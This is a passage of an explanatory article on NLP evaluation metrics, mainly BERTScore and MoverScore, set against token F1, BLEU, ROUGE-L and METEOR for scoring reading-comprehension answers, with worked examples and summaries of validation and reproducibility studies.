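# BERTScore and MoverScore as measures of answer and passage relevance in reading comprehension

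## How answers in reading comprehension are scored

Reading comprehension is a task in natural language processing in which a program answers questions about a text. Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so most studies use a metric, a formula that scores the program's answer by comparing it with a person's. BERTScore and MoverScore, both from 2019, are metrics that compare texts using word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words. Both were designed mainly for evaluating translations, summaries and image captions, and other researchers later applied them to answers, questions and passages in reading comprehension.

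Scoring an answer involves four texts: the passage, which many papers call the context; the question about the passage; the reference, an answer that a person wrote and the researchers treat as correct; and the candidate, the answer being scored, which usually comes from a model. Scoring is trivial when the program only has to pick from a list of options, but harder when it has to produce text.

One way to keep scoring manageable is to require that answers be copied from the passage. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the paragraph, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the reference answer is the single word "gravity". Researchers call such a stretch of text a span, and the SQuAD team saw it as a benefit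 that spans are easier to evaluate than free-form answers.

The alternative is to let people answer in their own words. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) gave annotators plot summaries of 1,567 books and film scripts and blocked copying from the summaries. One annotator, asked how Oscar is related to Dana, wrote "her son", a phrase that does not appear in the summary snippet about the two characters. These reference answers are still short, averaging 4.73 tokens (a token is roughly a word). About 44% of them appear word for word in the summary, but no span of the summary exactly matches the rest.

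### Exact match and F1

Exact match is 1 if the candidate and the reference are the same string and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. Count the tokens that the two answers share; divide by the number of tokens in the candidate to get precision P, and by the number in the reference to get recall R. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference is "gravity" and the candidate is "under gravity", precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is 0.

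Both scores depend on a cleaning step that papers often don't mention. Before comparing two answers, the official SQuAD program converts them to lower case, strips punctuation, and deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", in that order (*Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, in a copy hosted by the internet company Naver). If a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the best score. Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* cleans answers in the same way, but also accepts only an empty answer when the passage does not answer the question.

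Even people fall short of full marks on this scheme. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored human answers against other human answers, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%, although everyone copied their answers from the same paragraph.

### BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR

For freely written answers there was no agreed metric, as *A Survey on Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) noted, and researchers commonly borrowed from translation and summarization. Three of the borrowed metrics recur throughout the literature:

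- BLEU, from machine translation, is the share of the candidate's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for candidates that are too short. BLEU-1 counts single words only; BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four.
- ROUGE-L, from summarization, combines precision and recall over the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed.
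- METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, proposed for translation, pairs up words that are identical, have the same stem or are listed synonyms, weights recall far above precision, and takes off up to half the score when the matched words are scattered.

BLEU and ROUGE can give a correct answer a low score merely because it is long. *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020), a collection of answers with human scores, includes an example based on a story about two doors. The question is what feature the doors have, and the reference answer is "soundproofed". The candidate answer is a correct fourteen-word sentence beginning "They are heavily soundproofed". Only one of its words is in the reference, so its BLEU-1 score is 0.07 and its ROUGE-L score is 0.15. Human judges gave it 5 out of 5.

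NarrativeQA has two human answers to each question, so one can be scored against the other. On the test set, the human answers reached a ROUGE-L of 57.02 out of 100 and a BLEU-1 of 44.43. A program that was given the reference answers and picked the most similar span of the summary scored higher, with a ROUGE-L of 59.92 when it searched by ROUGE-L and a BLEU-1 of 55.55 when it searched by BLEU-1. The comparison slightly favors the program, which had two references to match while the people had one. Still, a good answer in a person's own words can easily score only about half of the maximum.

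### Two answers that word matching scores wrongly

*Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) compares metrics with human judgement and opens with two cases of scoring errors in opposite directions.

The first example comes from NarrativeQA. In the passage, two men, identified in parentheses as drug dealers, arrive at an apartment to pick up a package. The question is "Who comes to pick up the package the next day?" The references are "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer", and the candidate is "two men". The candidate shares no word with either reference, so the longest common subsequence has length zero and ROUGE-L is 0. METEOR also matches stems and synonyms, but "men" is neither a form of "dealers" nor a listed synonym, so METEOR is 0 too. The human score is 5 out of 5, and the passage shows that both phrases refer to the same people.

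The second case comes from ROPES, a dataset from *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (Lin, Tafjord and colleagues, 2019). ROPES tests whether programs can apply a cause and effect from a background paragraph to a new situation. In this case, David has exercise tips from a trainer. Tip A involves weight lifting and tip B does not, and the question is which tip would not make the skeletal muscle bigger. The reference answer is "tip B". The candidate answer, "tip A", is the only wrong option, and it has a human score of 1 out of 5 and a published F1 of 0.66.

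That number is odd. Each answer has two words and they share one, so precision and recall should both be 1/2, and F1 should be 0.5. The cleaning step accounts for the difference. Lower-casing turns "tip A" into "tip a", and the program then deletes the "a" as if it were an article. What remains is "tip" against "tip b":

P = 1/1, R = 1/2, F1 = (2 × 1 × 1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 0.667.

Truncated to two decimals, this result matches the published 0.66. Chen and colleagues do not describe their cleaning step, so this explanation is an inference, but no other simple reading of the formula gives that figure. In this calculation, cleaning removes the letter that identifies the candidate's answer, which gives the wrong answer a third more credit than it would otherwise get. By the same rule, "tip" alone would count as an exact match for the reference "tip A".

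The exercise question is not unusual in ROPES, where most questions have two sensible answers and labels such as "category A" and "category B" are common. A model that chose between the two tips at random would be right half the time and would average an F1 of about 0.83. For a similar reason, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs*, dropped F1 on ROPES and reported only exact match, pointing out that "Village A" and "Village B" can both be plausible answers to one question. Exact match correctly gives "tip A" zero, but it also wrongly gives zero to "two men".

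### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Word matching is all or nothing, so it treats the "men" in "two men" and "dealers" as simply different. Embeddings allow degrees of similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a model assigns to a word after training on a large body of text. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. Each list can represent an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions, where the arrows for similar words point in nearly the same direction.

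Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction. Multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

In two dimensions, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and the products of their matching coordinates add up to 24, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products cancel and the cosine is 0. The cosine ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

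As Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of text metrics, early embedding tools such as Word2Vec and GloVe represent each word with one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" has the same numbers whether it means the side of a river or a place to keep money. BERT, the Google language model that BERTScore is named after, produces contextual embeddings. It computes a word's numbers from the words around it, so "bank" gets different numbers in each context.

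With such a tool, a metric can pair "men" with "dealers" and score the match by their cosine similarity instead of giving it zero. Both are plural nouns for people, so their similarity is probably well above zero. More generally, a candidate answer that rephrases the reference should still get some credit. Chen and colleagues tried BERTScore on answers because it handles paraphrase better than word-matching metrics do.

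BERTScore solves this problem less fully than it appears to, though. "Two men" and "drug dealers" refer to the same people only because of the passage. In its ordinary form, BERTScore compares the candidate with the reference and doesn't use the passage, so any credit "two men" receives comes from a general similarity between men and dealers. "Two women" would presumably score nearly as high. BERTScore is unlikely to do better on the exercise tips, because "A" and "B" are both labels that follow the same word, and their embeddings are likely to be close.

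### How researchers test a metric

To find out whether a metric can be trusted, researchers compare its scores with people's scores for the same answers. In Chen and colleagues' *MOCHA*, whose instructions are typical, workers read the passage, the question, the reference and the candidate, then score how closely the candidate captures the information in the reference, from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("perfect"). Researchers usually summarize the comparison with a correlation coefficient. Three are in common use, and each is 1 for perfect agreement, around 0 for none and −1 for perfect reversal.

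Pearson's r measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line. With x for the human scores, y for the metric's scores and bars for averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks, so only the order of the answers counts. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of answers that human and metric scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Variants exist for ties, which are frequent on a five-point scale.

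Suppose that judges score four answers 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a metric scores them 0.80, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.95, reversing the order of the middle two. Pearson's r is then 0.83, Spearman's ρ is 0.80 and Kendall's τ is 0.67, so a τ from one study is not comparable with an r from another. The metric also gave the completely wrong answer 0.80. Correlation does not reflect this, so a metric can correlate well with human judges even if it gives every answer a high score.

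When human judges mark answers only as right or wrong, researchers often use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of right answers that score above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers that do, as the cut-off moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. In the example above, if 4 and 5 count as right, there are four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The metric scores the right answer higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

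A metric's correlation with human judgment can be much higher for whole systems than for single answers. Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on seven systems that translated from Chinese to English. They computed one METEOR score per system, from precision, recall and penalty pooled over the whole test set, and correlated these scores with the systems' average human scores. Pearson's r was 0.964, though seven systems are a small sample for a correlation. For single translations from the same data, it was 0.331. Pooling or averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels much of the random error, so a metric that is unreliable on any one sentence may still put seven systems in nearly the right order. A high system-level correlation therefore doesn't show that a metric can tell whether a particular answer is right.

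Some studies of reading comprehension report how metrics perform on both single questions and systems' overall scores, but many do not. *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (2018) compared metrics at both levels, using 500 questions from DuReader, a Chinese dataset, with answers from five competing systems and human scores from 1 to 5. In Oliva and colleagues' review, the original evidence for BLEU and ROUGE is for whole systems, while the original evidence for METEOR and BERTScore covers both levels. The tasks and correlation coefficients also differ from metric to metric.

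Averaging removes only errors that cancel. F1 gives credit for every "tip A" in place of "tip B", and this credit raises the average of a model that often makes such mistakes. In Lin and colleagues' test results for ROPES, a small language model scored higher on exact match with the background paragraph than without it (35.8% against 33.7%), but lower on F1 (45.5% against 46.1%). The two metrics therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether reading the paragraph helped, though the gaps are small and may be noise. The exact match gap is about 36 questions out of 1,710.

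## How BERTScore and MoverScore compute a score

Like token F1, BERTScore computes precision, recall and their harmonic mean, but it adds up degrees of similarity between words instead of counting identical words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed it as a general metric for generated text. Shortly afterwards, Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019) introduced MoverScore, which uses the same kind of embeddings but measures how far the words of one text would have to move in embedding space to match the words of the other.

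### From two texts to a table of cosines

BERTScore runs a language model separately on the reference and the candidate. The model's tokenizer splits each text into words and splits rare words into word pieces, which are common strings of letters. The model then produces one contextual embedding for each piece.

The model processes the two texts separately, so no word in the candidate can affect the embedding of a word in the reference. The word "tip" gets a slightly different embedding in the reference "tip B" than in the candidate "tip A" because its neighbor is different. Short answers give the model little context for its embeddings, and a one-word answer such as "gravity" has no surrounding words to provide any.

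BERTScore scales every embedding to length 1, which reduces the cosine to a plain sum of products. It then computes the cosine between every reference word and every candidate word. For the exercise question from ROPES, the result might look like this:

| | candidate: "tip" | candidate: "A" |
|---|---|---|
| reference: "tip" | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| reference: "B" | 0.40 | 0.80 |

These are made-up cosines, chosen for easy arithmetic, with similar embeddings for the labels A and B. Real cosines usually lie closer together.

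### Greedy matching

For recall, each reference word goes to its most similar candidate word, and BERTScore averages these best cosines. For precision, each candidate word goes to its most similar reference word. With r for the m reference words and c for the n candidate words,

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R).

In the example, BERTScore matches "tip" with "tip" and "B" with "A". Recall is (0.95 + 0.80)/2 = 0.875, and precision and F are the same, so the only wrong option in the exercise question scores 0.875.

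BERTScore matches words greedily, pairing each word with its most similar word in the other text even if that word already has a match. Suppose the candidate is "tip tip", which answers nothing. Both words match the single "tip" in the reference, so precision is 0.95. Token F1 would let the reference's "tip" match only once, giving a precision of 1/2. In BERTScore, recall falls instead, because the reference's "B" has a cosine of only 0.40 with its best match. Recall is therefore (0.95 + 0.40)/2 = 0.675, and F is 0.789.

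When a text has several references, Zhang and colleagues score the candidate against each one and keep the highest score, as the SQuAD program does. They recommend F as the default because it was reliable across their settings, while precision and recall each did best in some settings and badly in others.

### Weighting rare words

In the formulas above, every word has the same weight. BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight, using inverse document frequency, or idf:

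idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w).

A word that occurs in every reference has an idf of 0, and a word that occurs in one reference out of a hundred has an idf of 4.6. Recall becomes the average of each reference word's best cosine, weighted by idf, and precision changes in the same way. The weights depend only on the references, so they are the same for every system tested on the same data.

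This weighting helps a little with the exercise tips. If half of the references in a test set contain "tip" and a tenth contain "B", the two idf values are 0.69 and 2.30, and recall for "tip A" falls from 0.875 to

(0.69 × 0.95 + 2.30 × 0.80) / (0.69 + 2.30) = 0.835.

The letter that decides the answer now gets more weight. But however much weight "B" gets, recall can't fall below 0.80, the cosine between "B" and "A", because weighting changes only how much the similarity between two words counts, not the similarity itself.

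In Zhang and colleagues' tests, idf sometimes helped slightly with translations and sometimes not at all, so they left it off for most of their experiments. It clearly helped with image captions. References in reading comprehension are often short phrases, so ordinary words such as "it" and "is" may be rare among them. The idf formula would then give these words high weight, and a candidate that puts the right answer in a full sentence would lose precision on words that carry no information.

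### Choosing a layer

A model such as BERT computes its embeddings in layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous one. The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers and the larger has 24, so each word has 12 or 24 candidate embeddings to choose from.

To choose a layer, Zhang and colleagues computed BERTScore at every layer of each model on translations from the 2016 round of WMT, an annual machine translation conference, and kept the layer whose scores agreed best with human scores. Middle-to-late layers usually agreed best, and agreement dropped sharply in the last ones. The best layer was the 9th of 12 for the smaller BERT and the 17th of 24 for RoBERTa-large, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT that they recommend for English. For XLNet, a model with a different training method, the best layer was much earlier, the 5th of 12 in the small version and the 7th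 of 24 in the large one.

Zhang and colleagues describe BERTScore as a metric that isn't optimized for a particular task, and they trained no part of it on human scores. A small exception is the model layer, which they chose using human judgments of translated news sentences. A different layer might well suit two-word answers better.

### Why raw scores are high, and how rescaling helps

In practice, BERTScore values fall in a narrow range near the top of the cosine scale, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the geometry of contextual embeddings. If all word vectors point in roughly the same direction, even unrelated words have a high cosine. Greedy matching raises scores further because each word contributes its highest cosine rather than its average.

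To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues estimated what BERTScore gives to texts that have nothing to do with each other. For each language and model, they paired up random sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, until they had a million pairs. BLEU on these pairs was about zero. The average BERTScore of the pairs is the baseline b, and the rescaled score is

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b).

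An unrelated pair now gets about 0 and an identical pair still gets 1.

The baseline b can be calculated from the raw and rescaled scores that Zhang and colleagues report for translation systems. One German-to-English system had a raw F of 0.9433 and a rescaled F of 0.6642, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. The range from unrelated to identical text therefore takes up only the top 0.17 of the scale, and a raw score of 0.90 is only about 40% of the way from the baseline to a perfect match. An English-to-German system, scored with a multilingual version of BERT, had a nearly equal rescaled F of 0.6558 but a much lower raw F of 0.8674, which implies a baseline of about 0.61. Raw BERTScores from different models or languages are therefore not comparable, and a raw score is hard to interpret without the name of the model.

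Rescaling BERTScore does not help separate right answers from wrong ones, because it is a linear transformation and leaves the order of the answers, every correlation coefficient and the AUC unchanged. The baseline used for rescaling also comes from random sentences. A word compared with a two-word answer gets the higher of only two cosine similarities, which tends to be lower than the highest of the perhaps twenty it would have with a sentence. Unrelated short answers may therefore fall below the baseline and get negative rescaled scores, so zero has a less definite meaning for them than for sentences.

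### Word Mover's Distance

MoverScore replaces greedy matching with a rule from the Word Mover's Distance. *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner et al., 2015) defines this distance between two documents as the least distance that the embedded words of one must travel to reach the embedded words of the other. It is a special case of the earth mover's distance, the least total work needed to move one weighted set of points onto another.

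Every word in the candidate starts with some weight, like a small pile of earth, and every word in the reference is a hole with room for a certain weight. The weights in each text add up to 1. A transport plan F lists how much weight Fᵢⱼ moves from candidate word i to reference word j, and d is the distance between their embeddings. The Word Mover's Distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

minimize Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

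subject to: Fᵢⱼ ≥ 0; everything that leaves candidate word i adds up to its weight; everything that arrives at reference word j adds up to its weight.

MoverScore differs from BERTScore's greedy matching in requiring that all the weight on one text's words be moved to the other's, and that no word receive more than its share. A word may split its weight among several partners, so Zhao and colleagues call this alignment soft and BERTScore's matching hard.

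MoverScore uses the ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings. When all embeddings have length 1, that distance depends only on the cosine:

d = √(2 − 2 cos).

The cosines in the example, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, correspond to distances of 0.316, 0.632 and 1.095. If each word in a text has the same weight, the plan with the smallest total distance for the candidate "tip A" moves "tip" to "tip" and "A" to "B", and the distance is (0.316 + 0.632)/2 = 0.474. For "tip tip", the first "tip" takes up all the weight at "tip", so the second has to move to "B", and the distance is (0.316 + 1.095)/2 = 0.706.

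Two more candidates, both containing the right answer, show the effect of the transport conditions more clearly. For both, we assume that the same word in two different texts has a cosine similarity of 0.95 and that all other pairs have 0.40.

| Candidate for the reference "tip B" | Precision | Recall | F | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tip A" (wrong) | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.474 |
| "tip tip" (no answer) | 0.950 | 0.675 | 0.789 | 0.706 |
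| "tip tip B" (right, with a stutter) | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.446 |
| "it is tip B" (right) | 0.675 | 0.950 | 0.789 | 0.706 |

Transport prevents the repeated matching that raised BERTScore's precision for "tip tip", but BERTScore's recall already reflected the missing "B". The two methods differ more on "tip tip B". Every word in either text has a good match in the other, so greedy matching doesn't penalize the repetition. Under transport, "tip" carries two thirds of the candidate's weight but only half of the reference's, so the surplus of one sixth has to move to "B". The transport conditions thus make the score depend on the proportions of words in the two texts. This doesn't help here, because it puts a correct answer with a repeated word almost as far from the reference as the wrong answer.

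Neither rule fixes the scoring of "tip A", because both match its wrong letter to the obvious partner, at a cosine of 0.80. The correct answer "it is tip B" scores much worse than "tip A" on both measures, because two of its four words have no counterpart in the reference. Idf weights could fix this if "it" and "is" were common in the texts that supply the weights. If both words had a weight of zero, F would return to 0.95 and the distance to 0.316.

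The same thing happens with real sentences. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by their similarity to the reference. In one reference, the obstacle to finding work was poor knowledge of German, but the candidate translation had "English" instead of "German". Human judges ranked that translation 558th, while BERTScore ranked it 131st.

### What MoverScore adds

Kusner and colleagues' distance works with any embeddings. Zhao and colleagues tried several and added ways to combine words, layers and training data.

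MoverScore can match words or n-grams, which are sequences of n neighboring words. The embedding of an n-gram is the sum of its words' embeddings, each multiplied by the word's idf. The n-gram's weight in the transport problem is the sum of its words' idf values, divided by a constant so that all weights in the text add up to 1. Very common words therefore have almost no weight. Idf is optional in BERTScore but part of the definition of MoverScore, whose released code computes it separately for references and candidates. If a system began every answer with "it is", these words would be common among the candidates and so get almost no weight. The drawback is that an answer's score can change with the other answers in the same batch.

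If n is as large as the text, the whole text becomes one n-gram with one embedding. There is then nothing left to match, and the transport problem shrinks to the distance between two points:

sentence mover's distance = |E(candidate) − E(reference)|.

MoverScore has a separate variant that compares whole sentences. For a two-word answer such as "tip B", the word-pair variant also compares the whole answer, because the answer contains only one pair.

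Where BERTScore uses one layer, MoverScore combines the last five. For each coordinate of a word's embedding, it takes the five values from the five layers and computes their average, their maximum and their minimum. These are special cases of the power mean,

h = ((z₁ᵖ + … + z_Lᵖ) / L)^(1/p),

with p equal to 1, +∞ and −∞. If a coordinate has the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the results are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. MoverScore joins the three resulting lists end to end, so a word has 2,304 numbers where the smaller BERT has 768. The gain is mostly one of convenience. Power means performed about as well as the best single layer, and the best layer differed between language pairs, so they save the user from having to find it.

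Zhao and colleagues also trained BERT further before using it. Their best version was trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people labeled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They hoped that training on these labels would make BERT's embeddings reflect sentence meaning better. On translations, this training raised the average correlation with human scores by 1.8 points out of 100, more than training on either of two other collections.

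### BERTScore as a mover distance without the minimization

Zhao and colleagues call BERTScore a special case of their own approach. They support this with a short proposition that BERTScore's precision and recall can each be written as a "non-optimized" mover distance.

The proof for recall assigns a flow of 1/M from each reference word to its most similar candidate word, where M is a fixed number, and zero flow to every other candidate word. The "cost" of each of these routes is M/Z times the reference word's idf times the cosine similarity between the two words, where Z is the sum of the idf values in the reference. M cancels when each flow is multiplied by its cost, and the sum of the products equals the idf-weighted recall.

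This is correct as algebra, but it says less than the phrase "special case" suggests. The costs are similarities, so a high total is good, while in a transport problem a low total is good. Nobody minimizes anything, since greedy matching has fixed the flow in advance. And the flow doesn't have to respect the room at each candidate word, which is the condition that makes transport different. (With the proof's own choice of M, the number of words in the candidate, the flow doesn't even add up to 1 unless both texts have the same length. The number of reference words would work, and the result would not change.)

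A closer connection comes from leaving out one condition. Grünwald, Leiter and Eger (2022), in *Can we do that simpler?*, describe a fast approximation by Kusner and colleagues, the Relaxed Word Mover's Distance, which drops one of the two weight conditions. If the reference words have unlimited room, the cheapest plan is to send each candidate word to its nearest reference word, which is greedy matching. Suppose further that all words weigh the same and that the cost is the squared distance, 2 − 2 cos. The cheapest plan then costs exactly

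2 − 2P,

where P is BERTScore's precision. Dropping the other condition gives recall in the same way. BERTScore solves two easier problems, one for each direction, and combines their answers with a harmonic mean. Transport imposes both conditions at once.

Combining the two directions recovers most of what each misses. Zhao and colleagues compared the matching rules on translations from four languages into English, using embeddings from the 9th layer of BERT throughout. The average correlation with human scores was 0.694 for greedy recall, 0.704 for greedy precision, and about 0.717 both for their harmonic mean and for transport.

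Solving the transport problem exactly is slower in theory, because the work grows with the cube of the number of words. That hardly matters for short answers, and Grünwald and colleagues found that it hardly matters for sentences either, since computing the embeddings takes longer. Using approximate solutions in MoverScore saved no time, and agreement with human scores dropped substantially on two of three translation datasets, though it rose on the third. Switching to TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, kept 97% of the quality of BERTScore and similar metrics and was about five times faster.

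### How the two papers tested their metrics

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on machine translation, using translations and human scores from WMT. For single translations into English from seven languages in the 2018 data, Kendall's τ between BERTScore's F and the human scores averaged 0.365, compared with 0.234 for BLEU. BERTScore's correlation was higher than BLEU's for every language, and also higher than that of RUSE, a metric trained on human scores of earlier translations.

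For whole systems, the differences were much smaller, because BLEU already reached correlations of about 0.97 or more in six of the seven languages. The exception was Turkish, which had only five systems to compare. The correlations there were 0.657 for BLEU, 0.499 for BERTScore's F and 0.054 for BERTScore's recall. BERTScore's advantage is therefore mainly on single texts.

Image captions gave very different results for the three BERTScore variants. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each metric's scores for twelve captioning systems correlated with the share of each system's captions that people judged at least as good as human ones. The correlation was 0.888 for recall (0.917 with idf), −0.105 for precision, only 0.322 for F, which combines the two, and −0.019 for BLEU. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges preferred captions that mention the main objects in the picture, and recall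 measures whether the candidate covers what the reference mentions. In a smaller test on shortened texts, recall had the highest correlation with judgments of preserved meaning (0.64, against 0.36 for precision), while precision did better on grammar. These results don't settle which variant to use for scoring answers.

Zhao and colleagues tested MoverScore on four tasks. For translation they used single sentences from the 2017 WMT data, in seven languages, and reported these average values of Pearson's r:

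| Metric | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| BLEU for single sentences | 0.481 |
| METEOR++, a later version of METEOR | 0.610 |
| RUSE | 0.685 |
| BERTScore F | 0.719 |
| Word mover with word2vec | 0.471 |
| Word mover with ELMo | 0.631 |
| Word mover with BERT | 0.725 |
| Word mover with BERT trained on MultiNLI | 0.743 |
| Sentence mover with BERT trained on MultiNLI | 0.667 |

MoverScore reached 0.743, against 0.719 for BERTScore. With word2vec's fixed embeddings, the transport rule did slightly worse than BLEU. Switching to ELMo, an earlier contextual model, raised the figure by 0.16, and BERT raised it by another 0.09. Most of MoverScore's success on translations thus comes from the embeddings. The sentence-level variant trailed by 0.076, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that combining all the words of a sentence into one embedding loses important information.

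On news summaries from two evaluation rounds, MoverScore correlated with human scores of overall quality at 0.736 in 2008 and 0.754 in 2009, BERTScore at 0.724 and 0.739, and ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, at 0.703 and 0.704. Many of the summaries copy their wording from the articles, which Zhao and colleagues connect with ROUGE-1's fairly good performance. Answers that a model copies from a passage resemble such summaries in this respect.

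On image captions, MoverScore and BERTScore's recall did almost equally well on the measure described above (0.813 and 0.809). MoverScore did better on a second measure, the share of captions that people could not distinguish from human-written ones (0.810 against 0.749). Results were weakest on short system replies about restaurants and hotels, where no metric had a Spearman correlation above 0.30 with any human score. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to poor embeddings for names and numbers.

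Neither paper tested answers to questions. Zhang and colleagues argued that contextual embeddings would reflect a swap of cause and effect, but their closest test used word-scrambled paraphrases. In most of the evaluation data, judges compared whole sentences or paragraphs and rated them on a graded scale. In reading comprehension, an answer may be only two words long, and one of those words may determine whether it is correct.

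### Greedy and optimal matching under equal conditions

MoverScore's lead of 0.743 to 0.719 combines several changes: a different matching rule, further training on MultiNLI, five layers where BERTScore uses one, and different treatment of punctuation and word pieces. Zhang and colleagues went through MoverScore's released code, listed the differences, and gave the same extras to both metrics. They used the same 2017 translations and the same version of BERT. These are the averages of their figures over the seven languages:

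| Setting | Transport (single words) | Greedy matching (F) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| With idf | 0.713 | 0.718 |
| With idf, power means and MultiNLI | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| The same, without punctuation and later word pieces | 0.737 | 0.739 |

Greedy matching is level or slightly ahead in every row. The extras raise BERTScore too, though by less, and MultiNLI accounts for much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it isn't clear that transport is the better rule for evaluating text. They have an interest in that conclusion, but Zhao and colleagues also found a tie in their own comparison at the 9th layer, and acknowledge that soft alignment was only marginally better. They attribute this to contextual embeddings already containing information about the whole sentence, so that even a match between two single words is partly a match between their sentences.

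Chen, Belouadi and Steffen Eger, who had also worked on MoverScore, reached the same result in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022). They ran both metrics with the same BERT model on the 2017 translations, and both averaged 0.718. On data from 2015, 2016 and 2018, BERTScore was ahead by 0.010, 0.004 and 0.004. They found that the choice between ordinary BERT and BERT with extra training on sentence inference made more difference than the choice of matching rule.

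### Later checks on Word Mover's Distance and on the published results

MoverScore builds on Word Mover's Distance, which had a strong reputation in 2019. Kusner and colleagues had tested it by classifying documents according to the labels of the most similar ones, and reported about 60% fewer errors than with simple word counts. In *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021) found that most of this advantage came from an unequal comparison. Word Mover's Distance divides each document's word counts by its length, so that the weights add up to 1. The original tests didn't divide the simple word counts by length, so a long and a short document on the same topic looked very different.

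Sato and colleagues compared Word Mover's Distance with word counts after dividing both by length. The error rate with Word Mover's Distance was about 8% lower on the original data and about 5% lower after they removed duplicate documents. Giving rare words more weight, without any transport, cut errors by 14%.

Sato and colleagues also found why the gain was so small. The total difference between two documents' word proportions is itself a transport distance, in which every word is at distance 0 from itself and 2 from any other word. Distances between 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings come close to this pattern. Most pairs of different words are almost at right angles, so the distances between matched words cluster at zero for identical words and roughly 1 for the rest. This largely removes the degrees of similarity that were supposed to improve on word matching. When they reduced the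 embeddings to five dimensions, the distances spread out again.

This result doesn't carry over directly to MoverScore. A word's contextual embedding changes from one use to another, and unrelated words have high cosine similarities, whereas with word2vec they are near zero. The increase from 0.471 to 0.725 on translations also shows that BERT embeddings behave very differently from word2vec's. Still, the result removes one reason to expect that transport itself would improve a metric.

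Chen, Belouadi and Eger also tried to reproduce the published results. They reproduced BERTScore's translation results almost exactly. For MoverScore, they got an average of 0.737 on the 2017 data instead of the published 0.743, and the whole gap came from Finnish and Latvian. MoverScore's developers told the researchers that they had prepared the text differently for those two languages, which neither the paper nor the code mentions. The researchers also reproduced the summary results. Their correlations were about 0.1 lower than in the paper for captions and about 0.06 lower for the restaurant and hotel replies, the latter a drop of more than a quarter. The researchers had no original scripts for these two tasks and acknowledge that some of the mistakes may be their own.

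They then varied the preparation steps one at a time. On translations, changing the list of stopwords, the common words such as "the" and "of" that a program ignores, could shift a correlation of 0.7 by 0.06 to 0.11, several times MoverScore's original lead over BERTScore. Switching off idf usually lowered the correlation by less than 5%, but the reduction was more than 35% in one German-to-English dataset. Taking the idf values from other texts lowered Kendall's τ on the same dataset from 0.22 to 0.17. Punctuation rarely changed the result by more than 1%. BERTScore's developers publish a code that identifies the exact settings behind a score, and MoverScore's do not.

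Such settings could easily determine the score of a short answer. MoverScore keeps only the first piece of a split word, so if the tokenizer divides "soundproofed" into "sound", "proof" and "ed", the embedding of "sound" represents the whole answer. It also ignores stopwords when scoring summaries, but not when scoring translations. Most English stopword lists include "a", and the standard BERT model for these metrics does not distinguish capitals. The summary settings would therefore remove the label from "tip A" in the exercise question, much as the SQuAD program does, leaving only "tip", whose embedding would contain at most a trace of the "A".

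## Similarity, equivalence, correctness and relevance

BERTScore and MoverScore measure how alike two texts are. Researchers who score answers usually want to know something else, such as whether an answer is right or whether a passage helps with a question. These relations often hold together, which makes them easy to confuse. A short invented passage helps to separate them:

> Mara ran a bakery on Mill Lane. In 2011 a flood ruined the ovens, so she closed the bakery. In 2014 her nephew Tom opened a bookshop in the building.

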